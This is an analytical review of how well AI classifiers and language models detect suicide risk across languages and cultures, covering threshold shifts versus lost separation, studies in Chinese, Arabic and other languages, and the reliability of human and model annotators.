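The students may not be typical of the Chinese population. Zhou and colleagues suggest that young Chinese people are more open about emotional distress than older generations. They recommend a lower PHQ-9 cut-off for the general Chinese population, who may be less willing to report emotional symptoms or less aware of them. The study can't show how well this separate threshold would work, because it didn't compare PHQ-9 scores with clinical diagnoses.

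The setting may also matter as much as the country. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese participants revealed more psychological distress on a written questionnaire than in an interview. It isn't obvious which of these writing to a chatbot resembles more, because it is private, like filling in a form, but users have to find their own words, as in an interview.

Other research suggests that describing distress through the body is common everywhere. Galenkamp and colleagues cite several studies that call it a global tendency, and the Nepalese study describes it as universal, though possibly more common in cultures that put the group before the individual. In the German refugee study, all 20 Arabic-speaking refugees and migrants chose tiredness from a checklist of symptoms, but they all also chose feeling irritable or fed up. Neither symptom could help a classifier tell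 these participants apart, because everyone reported both.

People from one background can differ a lot. On the same checklist, all five women chose feeling down, but only 4 of the 15 men did. The numbers are tiny, but a system that looked for sadness in messages from Arabic speakers would apparently have found the women more easily than the men.

Larger samples show similar variation within groups that companies might treat as one. In Amsterdam, about 12% of people of South Asian Surinamese origin reported at least some thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks, compared with 6.5% of people of African Surinamese origin. Both groups have roots in Suriname and answered in Dutch. Krishnamurti and colleagues cite lifetime rates of suicidal thoughts among American veterans that range from 19.3% for Filipino veterans to 43.9% for Guamanian and CHamoru veterans. The 43.9% figure comes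 from so few people that the true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 75%, so even a separate estimate for each group may not be precise enough to use.

Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues warn clinicians against "othering" patients by seeing only their ethnicity. The experts whom Polzer and colleagues interviewed made the same point about their own communities, and advised clinicians to learn about a veteran's culture and then ask the veteran how it applies to them. A classifier that raised the score of every Korean message mentioning a headache would instead apply a group average to individuals without accounting for their circumstances. It would raise more false alarms for Koreans with ordinary headaches, and still miss a Korean who mentions neither headaches nor despair.

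Language is also a poor guide to culture. A Vietnamese American man who grew up in Texas may have learned at home never to mention suicidal thoughts, but write to a chatbot only in English. A company that set its thresholds by language would give him the same threshold as every other English speaker.

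## What happens to classifiers when the language changes

A classifier may miss more risk messages in one language than in another because its scores shift or because it no longer separates risk messages from ordinary ones well. In a shift, every message in the language scores lower than an equivalent English message would, whether or not it expresses risk, and lowering the threshold for that language fixes the problem. When separation is lost, risk messages and ordinary ones get similar scores, so no threshold can catch the risk messages without also flagging many ordinary ones.

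### A model with two curves

Suppose the scores of harmless English messages follow a bell-shaped normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of risk messages follow a curve of the same shape, but their average is d standard deviations higher, so d measures the separation. If t is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, then:

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

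recall = Φ(d − t)

With a separation of 3 and a threshold of 2.33, the classifier flags 1% of harmless messages and 75% of risk messages.

Suppose the company uses the same threshold in two other languages. In language A, all scores are one standard deviation lower than in English. In language B, harmless messages score as they do in English, but risk messages score one standard deviation lower, so the separation is 2. The last two columns show what happens if the company lowers the threshold by one standard deviation.

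| Language | Recall | False-alarm rate | Recall, lower threshold | False-alarm rate, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shift) | 37% | 0.04% | 75% | 1% |
| B (lost separation) | 37% | 1% | 75% | 9% |

Recall falls by half in both languages, but lowering the threshold restores the English result only in language A. At a base rate of 0.05%, lowering it adds about 50 false alarms for each extra risk message found in language A and about 440 in language B. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of a helpline banner, the change is worth making only in language A.

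The company can use the number of flags to help identify the fault. In English the classifier flags about 10,400 of every million messages, nearly all of them false alarms. In language A it flags about 630. A low base rate couldn't explain this drop, because at the English false-alarm rate there would be about 10,000 false alarms even if nobody were at risk. In language B the number of flags is only 2% lower than in English, so the company could easily overlook the fault.

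A company can correct a pure shift without labelled messages by setting each language's threshold to flag the same share of traffic, here about 1%. This would change almost nothing in language B. The method assumes that harmless messages are similar in both languages, which may be false if users write mostly about code in one language and mostly about their relationships in the other.

With labelled messages, researchers can measure separation directly. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen risk case scores higher than a randomly chosen case without risk. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A shift doesn't change the AUC because it keeps all the cases in the same order. In the two-curve model, reducing the separation from 3 to 2 lowers the AUC only from 0.98 to 0.92, but it reduces recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from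 75% to 37%.

### English and Chinese

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same material in English and in machine-translated Chinese, with instructions in the matching language. One task was to decide whether a conversation about a fictional person with a mental illness contained stigmatising remarks. Like suicide detection, this requires a yes-or-no judgement about sensitive text. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

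| Model and language | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 46.6% | 94.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 42.8% | 92.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3, English | 54.7% | 93.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3, Chinese | 44.1% | 92.7% | 3.0% |

Xu and Hu conclude that Chinese prompts lead to a more conservative threshold, which a company could correct simply by lowering it. However, Qwen3's precision suggests that some separation was lost. A stricter threshold normally raises precision, because it removes a larger share of false alarms than of correct flags. In the two-curve model, a stricter threshold that cut Qwen3's recall to 44.1% would also have cut its false-alarm rate to about 2% and raised its precision to about 95%, but precision stayed at 93%. This evidence is weak because each row is based on only about 11 to 16 false alarms.

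A second test gives stronger evidence of lost separation. The original instructions told the models to act as a competent annotator, and Xu and Hu repeated the task without that sentence. GPT-4o's recall was 52.5% in English and 38.9% in Chinese, and its precision fell from 93.4% to 83.0%. These figures imply that its false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to 7%. Qwen3 also had more misses and more false alarms in Chinese. Lost separation can produce this pattern, but a shift can't, because it moves recall and the false-alarm rate in the same direction. Xu and Hu ran this test fewer times than the main one and treat it as a check on the direction of the effect.

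In the other task, the models sorted social-media posts into four levels of depression severity. The top level covered clear suicidal thoughts, plans or intent, recent self-harm and extreme loss of functioning. GPT-4o rated 18.5% of posts too low in English and 21.7% in Chinese. Qwen3 rated 12.4% too low in English and 15.4% in Chinese. In both languages, each model chose the right level for less than half of the posts.

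GPT-4o's errors look partly like a shift toward lower ratings, since it also rated slightly fewer posts too high in Chinese (35.0%, down from 36.9%). Qwen3 rated more posts too low in Chinese, but the share it rated too high stayed at 42.9%. Both models' ratings fell most for moderate and severe posts. This narrows the gap between severe and mild posts, where separation matters most for suicide risk.

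A lack of training data probably doesn't explain the missed cases, because Chinese is one of the best-represented languages online. Xu and Hu suggest that text in each language reflects different attitudes to mental illness. When they gave GPT-4o a questionnaire about the shame of seeking psychological help, its average answer was 2.33 out of 5 in English and 2.86 in Chinese, where higher scores mean more stigma. They didn't test whether these attitudes cause the missed cases. If the attitudes are the cause, training on additional ordinary Chinese text might not help.

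### Arabic helpline calls

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) studied suicide risk itself, using calls to Lebanon's national helpline. Speech-recognition software transcribed the Levantine Arabic on site, and another program removed names before the researchers received the text. They then used a language model to translate each transcript into English.

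The helpline's operators had already asked callers a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts. Ma and colleagues counted a call as at-risk if the caller reported a wish to be dead or general suicidal thoughts, and as high-risk if the thoughts involved a method, an intention to act or a plan. The at-risk test set had 39 positive calls out of 75, and the high-risk test set had 18 out of 60.

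The main comparison used AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, on the original transcripts and Llama 3.3, a general model, on the translations. The researchers tested each model before and after fine-tuning (further training) on about 240 to 300 labelled calls.

| Task | Arabic recall | Arabic false-alarm rate | Arabic AUC | English recall | English false-alarm rate | English AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
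| At-risk, before | 12.8% | 0% | 0.57 | 38.5% | 22% | 0.65 |
| At-risk, after | 74.4% | 28% | 0.82 | 76.9% | 25% | 0.87 |
| High-risk, before | 0% | 0% | 0.59 | 61.1% | 14% | 0.85 |
| High-risk, after | 66.7% | 7% | 0.91 | 88.9% | 14% | 0.93 |

Before fine-tuning, AceGPT flagged 5 of the 39 at-risk calls and raised no false alarms. Its threshold was too high, but lowering it would have flagged almost as large a share of the callers without risk as of those at risk, because the model, with an AUC of 0.57, could barely rank at-risk calls above the others. Fine-tuning corrected the threshold and much of the poor separation between the two groups.

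After fine-tuning, the gap between Llama and AceGPT on high-risk calls is partly due to their thresholds. Llama found 16 of the 18 calls (89%) and AceGPT found 12 (67%), but Llama also raised 6 false alarms while AceGPT raised 3. If the scores followed the two-curve model and AceGPT had the same false-alarm rate as Llama, it would have found about 79% of the calls, closing about half the gap. With only 18 high-risk calls, the rest of the gap could easily be chance.

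The main comparison can't show the effect of language, since the two languages used different models. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned five models in both languages on the same calls. These are the results for high-risk calls, with each model's size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Recall, Arabic | Recall, English | AUC, Arabic | AUC, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.8% | 50.0% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
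| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.4% | 72.2% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.6% | 88.9% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| AceGPT 8B | 33.3% | 77.8% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| AceGPT 70B | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

For three of the models, recall and AUC were clearly higher in English, which suggests that they separated high-risk calls from other calls better. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model found more high-risk calls in English even though its AUC was lower, so it gained recall by flagging calls more readily. Someone who saw only its recall would wrongly conclude that translation had made the classifier better at recognising risk.

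Even the best result here would be too weak to score every message in a chatbot. In the two-curve model, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of about 2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would find about 39% of risk cases. A helpline can accept a false-alarm rate of 14%, because nearly a third of the calls in the high-risk task were positive and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a supervisor's time.

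### Hints and open statements

The best models in the Lebanese study were better at separating high-risk calls from other calls than at separating at-risk ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that callers state a plan or an intention directly but express milder suicidal thoughts indirectly, in words they also use for general distress. If so, a classifier would separate calls less well in any language whose speakers rely more on hints.

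*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) found a similar gap within English. Four language models replied to 17 scripted conversations with people caring for relatives, and another model judged whether the replies recognised a crisis. On average, the four models recognised 36.9% of explicit signals, such as "I want to die", and 13.8% of masked ones, such as "don't know how much longer". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 58.3% and 31.2%.

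These rates may be too low, since they rely on one model's judgement, which Madad had not yet compared with human ratings. The difference between the two kinds of signal is more informative, because the same model scored both. But without a matching false-alarm rate, the difference can't show whether a lower threshold would help. Many exhausted carers who aren't suicidal say they can't go on much longer, so the more likely problem seems to be that the classifier has become worse at telling suicidal and non-suicidal people apart.

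A gap of this size could make recall differ between languages even if a classifier handled both equally well. Suppose it finds 36.9% of explicit messages and 13.8% of masked ones in both languages. If 80% of risk messages are explicit in one language and 20% in the other, overall recall is 32% in the first and 18% in the second. To check for this, a company would need to report recall separately for explicit and masked messages in each language.

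### Results that can't identify the fault

Many multilingual studies report only accuracy or F1, which mix misses and false alarms. One model tested by Ma and colleagues missed every high-risk call and had an F1 of 0.41, averaged over positive and negative calls. Another flagged every caller in the at-risk test and had an average F1 of 0.34. From these scores alone, both models look mediocre, and a reader can't tell that they fail in opposite ways.

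*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on eight collections of posts about depression or suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. On the four collections about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o, given no examples, had F1 scores ranging from 0.75 in Spanish to 0.86 in Portuguese. The posts and labels came from different research groups, so the gap may have little to do with language.

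Better instructions made almost as much difference. When Raihan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and attend to emotions, its F1 rose to 0.84 in Spanish and 0.94 in Portuguese. A company that compares a model's performance across languages should therefore check whether it has put equal effort into the instructions for each language.

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on English social-media posts with its accuracy on Google Translate's Swahili versions of them. When the model judged whether a post described a source of stress, its accuracy fell from 90.3% in English to 82.3% in Swahili, so its error rate nearly doubled. On the easier question of whether a post was about COVID, accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points. No native speaker checked the translations, so some posts may have lost the evidence of stress in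 translation.

### Newer and smaller models

Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models may have smaller gaps between languages. But a company that scores every message needs a cheap classifier, and Anthropic uses a small one on Claude.ai. In the Lebanese study, the smallest model had by far the largest difference in AUC between Arabic and English, so a good result from a company's largest model is weak evidence about how its classifier performs across languages.

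Newer models don't always handle these conversations better either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two models from 2026, reports that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm got worse. Updating the instructions that Claude.ai gives the model largely fixed these problems and others with child safety. A problem that new instructions can fix resembles a misplaced threshold more than a lost ability to distinguish users at risk from others. A company would still need to check that instructions tested in English had the same effect in Thai or Swahili.

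### Telling the model where the user lives

A simple repair might be to tell the model the user's country so that it can apply any relevant cultural knowledge. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether language models have usable cultural knowledge. They described a depressed person from Japan, China, India, the United States, Canada or Australia and asked the models to choose that person's symptoms from a list of 14.

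The researchers expected more bodily symptoms for the Asian countries, as in much of the clinical literature. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and settings showed that pattern. The models favoured tiredness and depressed mood regardless of country. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the answers closer to the expected pattern in 15 of the 30 combinations.

Matching the pattern might not have helped a classifier anyway. In the questionnaire study by Zhou and colleagues, German students reported more tiredness than equally depressed Chinese students, so a model that applied the usual generalisation would have been wrong about these students.

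The models also almost never chose suicidal thoughts as a symptom. On a scale where 1 means choosing a symptom whenever possible, suicidal thoughts averaged 0.00 with English prompts and 0.06 with local-language ones, compared with about 0.6 for tiredness. Sakai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress the topic. They didn't ask the models to detect suicidal thoughts in text, so the result doesn't show that the models would miss such thoughts there.

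### Training on messages in the language

The most direct way to improve separation is to train the classifier on labelled messages that speakers of the language wrote or spoke themselves. Raihan and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on each of their eight collections, and F1 rose in 29 of the 32 cases. Ministral, the weakest model, gained 0.22 on average, and R1, the strongest, gained 0.06. The largest drop was Llama 3.2's in Bengali, from 0.73 to 0.65. Training in a language can therefore make a classifier worse, and the company needs separate test messages to check whether it has.

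F1 can't show how much of these gains came from better separation between the classes, but AceGPT's AUC rose after fine-tuning on the Lebanese calls, which is evidence that training can improve separation.

Training data can also include explanations of local idioms. For *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) recorded 432 spoken answers to questions about sleep, appetite and other symptoms. Psychologists, linguists and native speakers rated the severity of each answer and explained its slang. For example, they noted that "my head just dey heavy" can mean low energy or mental fatigue.

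After fine-tuning on most of these answers, GPT-4.1 assigned the right severity level to 94.5% of the test answers, compared with 82.7% for Gemma 3 and 71.8% for Phi-3, two smaller models. The test had only 42 answers, and Olufadewa and colleagues don't give GPT-4.1's accuracy before training, so the gain from the Pidgin data is unknown. The speakers were also answering direct questions about symptoms, and those answers are easier to interpret than a hint in a chat about something else.

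The main difficulty with this approach is collecting the data. The Lebanese researchers started with 987 transcripts but could use only 383. Many had no matching record of the operator's assessment, and others had conflicting or incomplete ones. Under privacy rules, the recordings also could not leave the helpline, so nobody outside it could listen to them when a transcript was unclear.

### Translating first

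Translation lets a company use a classifier that already works well in English. It improved separation on the high-risk Lebanese calls for three of the five models. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' greater exposure to English made up for what the translation lost.

Research on other kinds of text also gives this approach some support. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that, for detecting toxic comments, translating into English and using one fixed classifier beat off-the-shelf classifiers in 12 of 16 languages. Translation was most useful for languages without a classifier fine-tuned for the task. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a milder form of translation, in which a language model read transcripts of Chinese speech and described the signs of suicide risk in English. Classifiers trained on these descriptions did better than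 ones trained on Chinese descriptions in one of two tasks, but the best accuracy was only 64% to 66%.

Translation can also remove evidence that no classifier can recover. If the English text no longer distinguishes feeling *dusukasi* from having it, a message about one gets the same score as a message about the other, and no threshold can separate them.

Raihan and colleagues tested a harsher version of this problem by translating posts into English and then back into the original language. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o's F1 fell by 0.07 on all eight collections. It fell no more in Spanish, where the translations preserved the meaning worst, than in Portuguese, where they preserved it best, although the researchers conclude that poor translations cause larger drops. Because the posts were translated twice, the test probably overstates the damage from translating into English once.

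Translation sometimes fails altogether. Ma and colleagues had to drop 29 of 438 transcripts (7%) because the English version was incomplete or malformed. Researchers can leave these calls out of a study, but in a live service each failure could hide someone at risk. A company could guard against this by also scoring the original text and acting if either version passes its threshold. This would catch some extra cases but would also combine the false alarms from both versions.

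### Adding a list of idioms

A lexicon of idioms could give a classifier information missing from its training data. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (Kandala, Kandala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that links everyday expressions in languages such as Hindi, Kannada and Marathi to each other and to clinical terms. One such expression is the Hindi *man ka bhoj*, a burden on the mind or heart. Language models would suggest the links, and native speakers, clinicians and cultural experts would check them.

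The design allows for ambiguity better than a list of phrases would. Each link carries a confidence score, and experts who disagree can keep several interpretations. For example, *ghabraahat*, a Hindi word for anxiety or unease, is listed as a possible sign of anxiety if the feeling persists, but not as a diagnosis by itself. Kandala and colleagues present a plan for building and testing the network, so how much it would improve separation is still unknown.

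How much the list helps depends on how the company uses it. If the company adds points to every message that contains an idiom, the scores of ordinary messages rise too, causing many false alarms, as described earlier for "thinking too much". The list is more likely to help if the classifier combines the idiom with other evidence in the message.

### Reading the whole conversation

Earlier messages may clarify a hint that is ambiguous on its own. The two-curve model gives an idea of how much this context could improve a classifier's separation, but neither OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries nor Madad's long conversations show the actual gain.

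Suppose a classifier has a separation of 2 on single messages, which gives 37% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a person at risk hints at suicide in four messages and the errors in the four scores are independent, averaging the scores doubles the separation to 4 and raises recall to 95%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent when one person writes all four messages. If the classifier misses an idiom in the first message, it will probably miss it in the fourth. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, averaging four messages gives a separation of 2.5 and a recall of 58%. At that correlation, averaging more messages never raises the separation to 3, the classifier's separation in English.

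Averaging can even make detection worse. If only one of the four messages hints at risk and the other three are about homework, the separation falls from 2 to 1, even if the errors are independent, and recall drops to about 9%. The classifier needs to connect the relevant messages, such as a goodbye to a friend today and a remark last week about being a burden, without the homework messages weakening the signal.

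## Who decides what counts as a true case

To measure recall, a company needs to know which messages express real risk. It usually asks people to label some messages, then treats these reference labels as the truth. If the annotators miss cases in one language, the company may overestimate its recall in that language.

Suppose 1,000 messages in a language express real risk and annotators recognise 700 of them. The classifier flags 630 of the 700, so its measured recall is 90%. If it also misses the 300 that the annotators missed, its true recall is 63%. The table shows what happens if it catches some of those 300.

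| Share of the 300 missed cases that the classifier flags | Measured recall | True recall | Correct flags counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 63% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 78% | 150 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 270 |

True recall is probably closer to the first row if the classifier learned from labels by similar annotators, because it would have learned their mistakes. If annotators recognise 95% of cases in English, a measured recall of 90% means a true recall of at least 86%. The company would report the same figure for both languages but could be missing more than twice as many people in one as in the other.

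Annotators can also label too many messages as true cases. At a base rate of 0.05%, a million messages contain 500 real cases. If annotators recognise all 500 but also mislabel one harmless message in 1,000, they add about 1,000 false cases. A perfect classifier would then have a measured recall of 33%, because it would flag only 500 of the roughly 1,500 labelled cases.

A company could ask an expert to re-read only the items on which the classifier and the annotators disagree, but the expert would miss the errors that both make. For *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), a suicide prevention expert re-examined 300 labels on written case narratives and found labelling problems in 38% of cases where a language model disagreed with the annotator and 13% of cases where they agreed. At those rates, if the model and the annotator agreed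 on 80% of all items, most of the problems would be in items where they agreed.

### Clinicians reading messages

Clinicians are an obvious choice of annotator, and researchers usually judge their labels by how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when cases are rare, since two people who each flag a random 1% of messages agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

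A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology decide whether each of 94 messages called for a crisis resource. They agreed on 80 messages (kappa = 0.59). The first trainee selected 18 messages and the second selected 26, so they had 15 in common. A classifier that copied the second trainee perfectly would have a recall of 83% against the first trainee's labels, while one that copied the first would have a recall of 58% against the second's.

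In a pilot with 19 of the messages, every disagreement on this question came from two gaps in the definition. One was whether self-harm includes injuring oneself without wanting to die. A written rule settled that, which hiring more annotators wouldn't have done.

The psychiatrists who labelled Reddit posts for Krishnan and colleagues agreed much more closely. Three of them independently rated 20 posts and never differed by more than one severity level. Their kappas, calculated with partial credit for near misses, were 0.94 to 0.96. But all three worked in one department of an American hospital, so they could easily share a blind spot about how people elsewhere express suicidal thoughts. One psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts.

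OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a chatbot's response was desirable. If half the responses were desirable, that would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. These figures don't measure how reliably the clinicians detect suicide risk, because two clinicians might both think a user is suicidal and still disagree about whether the reply was too blunt. The company's clinical network has experience in 60 countries, but OpenAI doesn't say whether agreement was lower between countries.

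Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, re-analysed an earlier study of chatbot replies and found higher agreement on whether a reply named a specific source of help (kappa 0.82) than on whether it directly recognised the risk (0.64). Their own experiment used 43 therapists and trainees, all in the United States and 79% of them white. Although this panel is reasonable for testing replies against American clinical practice, it is poorly suited to labelling messages from Lagos or Dhaka.

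### Helpline operators

Operators can ask callers what they mean. In the Lebanese helpline study, the labels came from callers' answers to the five questions about suicidal thoughts in the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. A caller who has only hinted at suicide may say yes when asked, so the label can capture risk that someone reading a transcript would miss.

Operators also work under time pressure, and their records are often incomplete. Ma and colleagues found 438 usable transcripts with at least one answer recorded, but only 280 had all five. They dropped calls in which a missing answer could have changed the label, because treating blanks as "no" might have taught the models to miss people at risk.

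They also warn that one wrong "yes" makes the whole label positive, and conclude that all label errors are false positives. That seems too optimistic. A caller who hides suicidal thoughts out of shame will answer "no" to everything, and the label will be negative. If a classifier then correctly detects a hint of those thoughts in the call, the test counts it as a false alarm.

### Community members and people with lived experience

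*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) tested whether members of a community read its messages better than outsiders do. The study used 321 American adults and 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums, including ones for veterans, mothers and non-binary people. Insiders knew which forum a post came from, while outsiders saw only the text. Both groups rated the poster's distress, which is broader than suicide risk.

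Insiders matched their community's overall label 82.3% of the time, and outsiders did so 80.5% of the time. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers had chosen most of the posts for signs of distress that anyone could recognise. Among 240 posts chosen at random, fathers' odds of seeing distress in a post from the fathers' forum were about seven times those of outsiders.

Insiders sometimes see less need than outsiders do. Outsiders thought the writer was seeking support in 86% of the randomly chosen veterans' posts, while veterans thought so in 63%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The veterans rating the posts may have correctly recognized ordinary military bluntness, or they may have applied the norm of self-reliance that keeps some veterans from getting help.

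The study can't separate the effect of belonging to a community from the effect of knowing where a post came from. But insiders who had only browsed the forum for 5 to 10 minutes did almost as well as regular users, so giving annotators some context may be an easy improvement. This is unlikely to work as well when the language is unfamiliar.

People who have been suicidal can explain what they meant by words that a clinician finds ambiguous. But they are a selected group, because they survived and are willing to talk about having been suicidal, which many people at risk are not. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, drew on feedback from people with lived experience when developing a rubric for scoring chatbots, but licensed clinicians provided all the human ratings. Including people with lived experience among the annotators would show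 whether they recognise cases that other annotators miss.

Annotators with local knowledge can still share local prejudices. One who believes that devout people are never suicidal may label a prayer for death as harmless, even though they understand every word.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can label thousands of messages cheaply, and they may agree while applying different thresholds. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge 3,000 chatbot messages from simulated conversations. One question was whether a crisis was present, and all three models gave the same answer for 93% of the messages. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two annotators, was 0.80.

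Yet Anthropic's model flagged 16.2% of the messages, Google's 12.0% and OpenAI's 10.7%. A company using these labels to estimate a base rate would get a figure about 50% higher from Anthropic's model than from OpenAI's.

A psychologist also labelled 173 of the messages and flagged 12. Anthropic's model flagged 25 of the same messages, Google's 17 and OpenAI's 14, and each missed two or three of the psychologist's 12. Only one person labelled these messages, so some of the extra flags could be real cases that the psychologist missed. The 3,000 messages came from only 20 scripted scenarios, and agreement could be lower on real conversations, which vary more.

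A model can rate conversations consistently and still be wrong, for example by misinterpreting an idiom the same way every time. In Bentley and colleagues' study, each model rated the same conversations five times, and its ratings were highly consistent, with an alpha of at least 0.92. A majority vote among several models helps only if they make different mistakes, but all three of Keeman and Keeman's models tended to mistake empty warmth for empathy.

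Aquilina and colleagues found that models can be biased in opposite directions. Compared with each community's own labels, Olmo-3, a small open model, rated distress too high in 42% of posts and too low in 4%, while Claude Opus 4 rated it too high in 10% and too low in 34%. When the researchers told the open models to take the perspective of the post writer's community, overestimates on the men's forum fell from 27% to 24%, but underestimates rose from 12% to 18%. Newer models may behave differently, but a company would have to check that in each language.

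Labels depend on the wording of the question as well as on the model. Lyu and colleagues had a Llama model apply a rule that replies to people in crisis must include an American emergency or crisis number. The model marked 55 of the 65 replies that already had a number as needing one. When they asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, its answer was yes for 54. Narrow factual questions may therefore produce better labels than a request for an overall verdict.

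### Translated and invented test messages

Real messages are hard to collect, so a company may translate an English test set instead. The translated set contains only what English speakers chose to say. It might include a Hindi version of "I'm a burden to everyone", but not an Indian woman's complaint about "tension" at home.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of risk messages phrased as an English speaker would phrase them and 40% of those in local idioms. Recall on a test set translated from English would be 90%. If half the real messages used local idioms, the true recall would be 65%.

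Another option is to have a language model play users from different countries. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, started with 12 English descriptions of depressed patients, covering their symptoms, life history and way of communicating. They changed only the nationality and language in each description and left the rest in English. A model playing a therapist then interviewed each patient in the chosen language, and five models compared pairs of interviews to identify the more depressed patient. The table shows how often they were right, excluding ties.

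| Model judging the interviews | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |

Every model did best in English. No clinician or native speaker checked the interviews, so the weaker results in other languages could come from the invented patients, the models assessing them, or both. The study measured depression severity, not suicide risk.

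Even perfect scores in Bengali would have shown only that the models could recognise symptoms taken from an English description. Adding "Bangladeshi" to that description provides no new evidence about how Bangladeshis talk. The model has to infer this from its training data, which may contain little ordinary Bengali conversation about suicide and many stereotypes.

The instructions given to a simulated user are also a poor substitute for a human label, even in English. Bentley and colleagues told models to play users with assigned levels of suicide risk and openness. Clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended risk level 72% of the time, and when they chose a different level, it was nearly always lower. Their ratings of openness matched the instructions only 37% of the time. A company that wants to measure recall separately for explicit and implicit messages therefore needs people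 to check which type each message is.

### Collecting better labels

Researchers who design mental health questionnaires face a similar problem. *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions* (Cork, Kaiser and White, 2019) reviewed 29 papers on building these idioms into measures or treatments. Most of the measures had moderate to high validity, but many papers described their translation methods poorly.

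A company should first write down what counts as a case, including whether to count borderline examples such as self-injury without a wish to die, past attempts and worries about a friend. Otherwise annotators in each country will make up their own rules, and differences in definition will look like differences in recall.

Next, the company needs local examples. The studies in the review most often used focus groups, in-depth interviews with well-informed local people, and free-list interviews, in which people name everything they can think of on a topic. An interviewer could ask how people in the area would let a friend know they no longer wanted to live, and which similar phrases are harmless. Most of the studies interviewed community members instead of patients, so the company would also need to include people who have been suicidal.

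The annotators should be native speakers from more than one region. Someone from Beirut may misread a message from Muscat or Casablanca, although people in all three cities speak Arabic. Cork and colleagues note that most studies used a single language in places where people use several. A chatbot's annotators would also need to handle messages that switch between languages.

If the company translates its guidelines, a second translator who hasn't seen the original should translate them back for comparison. None of the papers in the review clearly reported using several translators in each direction, and only five had a committee review the result. Back-translation can also miss errors. If a guideline lists "I feel blue" and the translator uses the local word for the colour, the phrase will translate back exactly even if it means nothing to local readers. Testing the guidelines on local annotators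 should reveal this.

Finally, the company should keep every annotator's label, along with their region. If only one of three annotators knows an idiom, a majority vote will label the message harmless. Aquilina and colleagues used a statistical model that gives less weight to inconsistent annotators, but such a model could also discount the one person who understood the idiom. Lyu and colleagues used the more experienced trainee's label to settle most disagreements. When they recalculated their results with the other trainee's labels, the Llama model's miss rate changed from 2 in 13 to 1 in 18. A company could report recall both ways for each language to show how much the figure depends on the choice of annotator.

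Better local knowledge won't remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms. One Haitian depression questionnaire in the review had acceptable recall but lower specificity, and its developers couldn't raise specificity without missing too many real cases.

### One definition or a local one

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a true case should be universal. An etic approach applies the same concept everywhere, even where it comes from outside the local culture, while an emic approach starts from the concepts local people use.

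The main argument for a universal definition is that it makes recall comparable across hotlines. The Lebanese helpline's labels depend only on answers about suicidal thoughts. *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (2024) describes a Beijing hotline's scale, which covers 12 elements, including past attempts and acute life events, for a total of 0 to 16 points. A caller who denies suicidal thoughts but has attempted suicide before would get points in Beijing and a negative label in Lebanon. A recall of 80% would therefore measure different things at the two hotlines.

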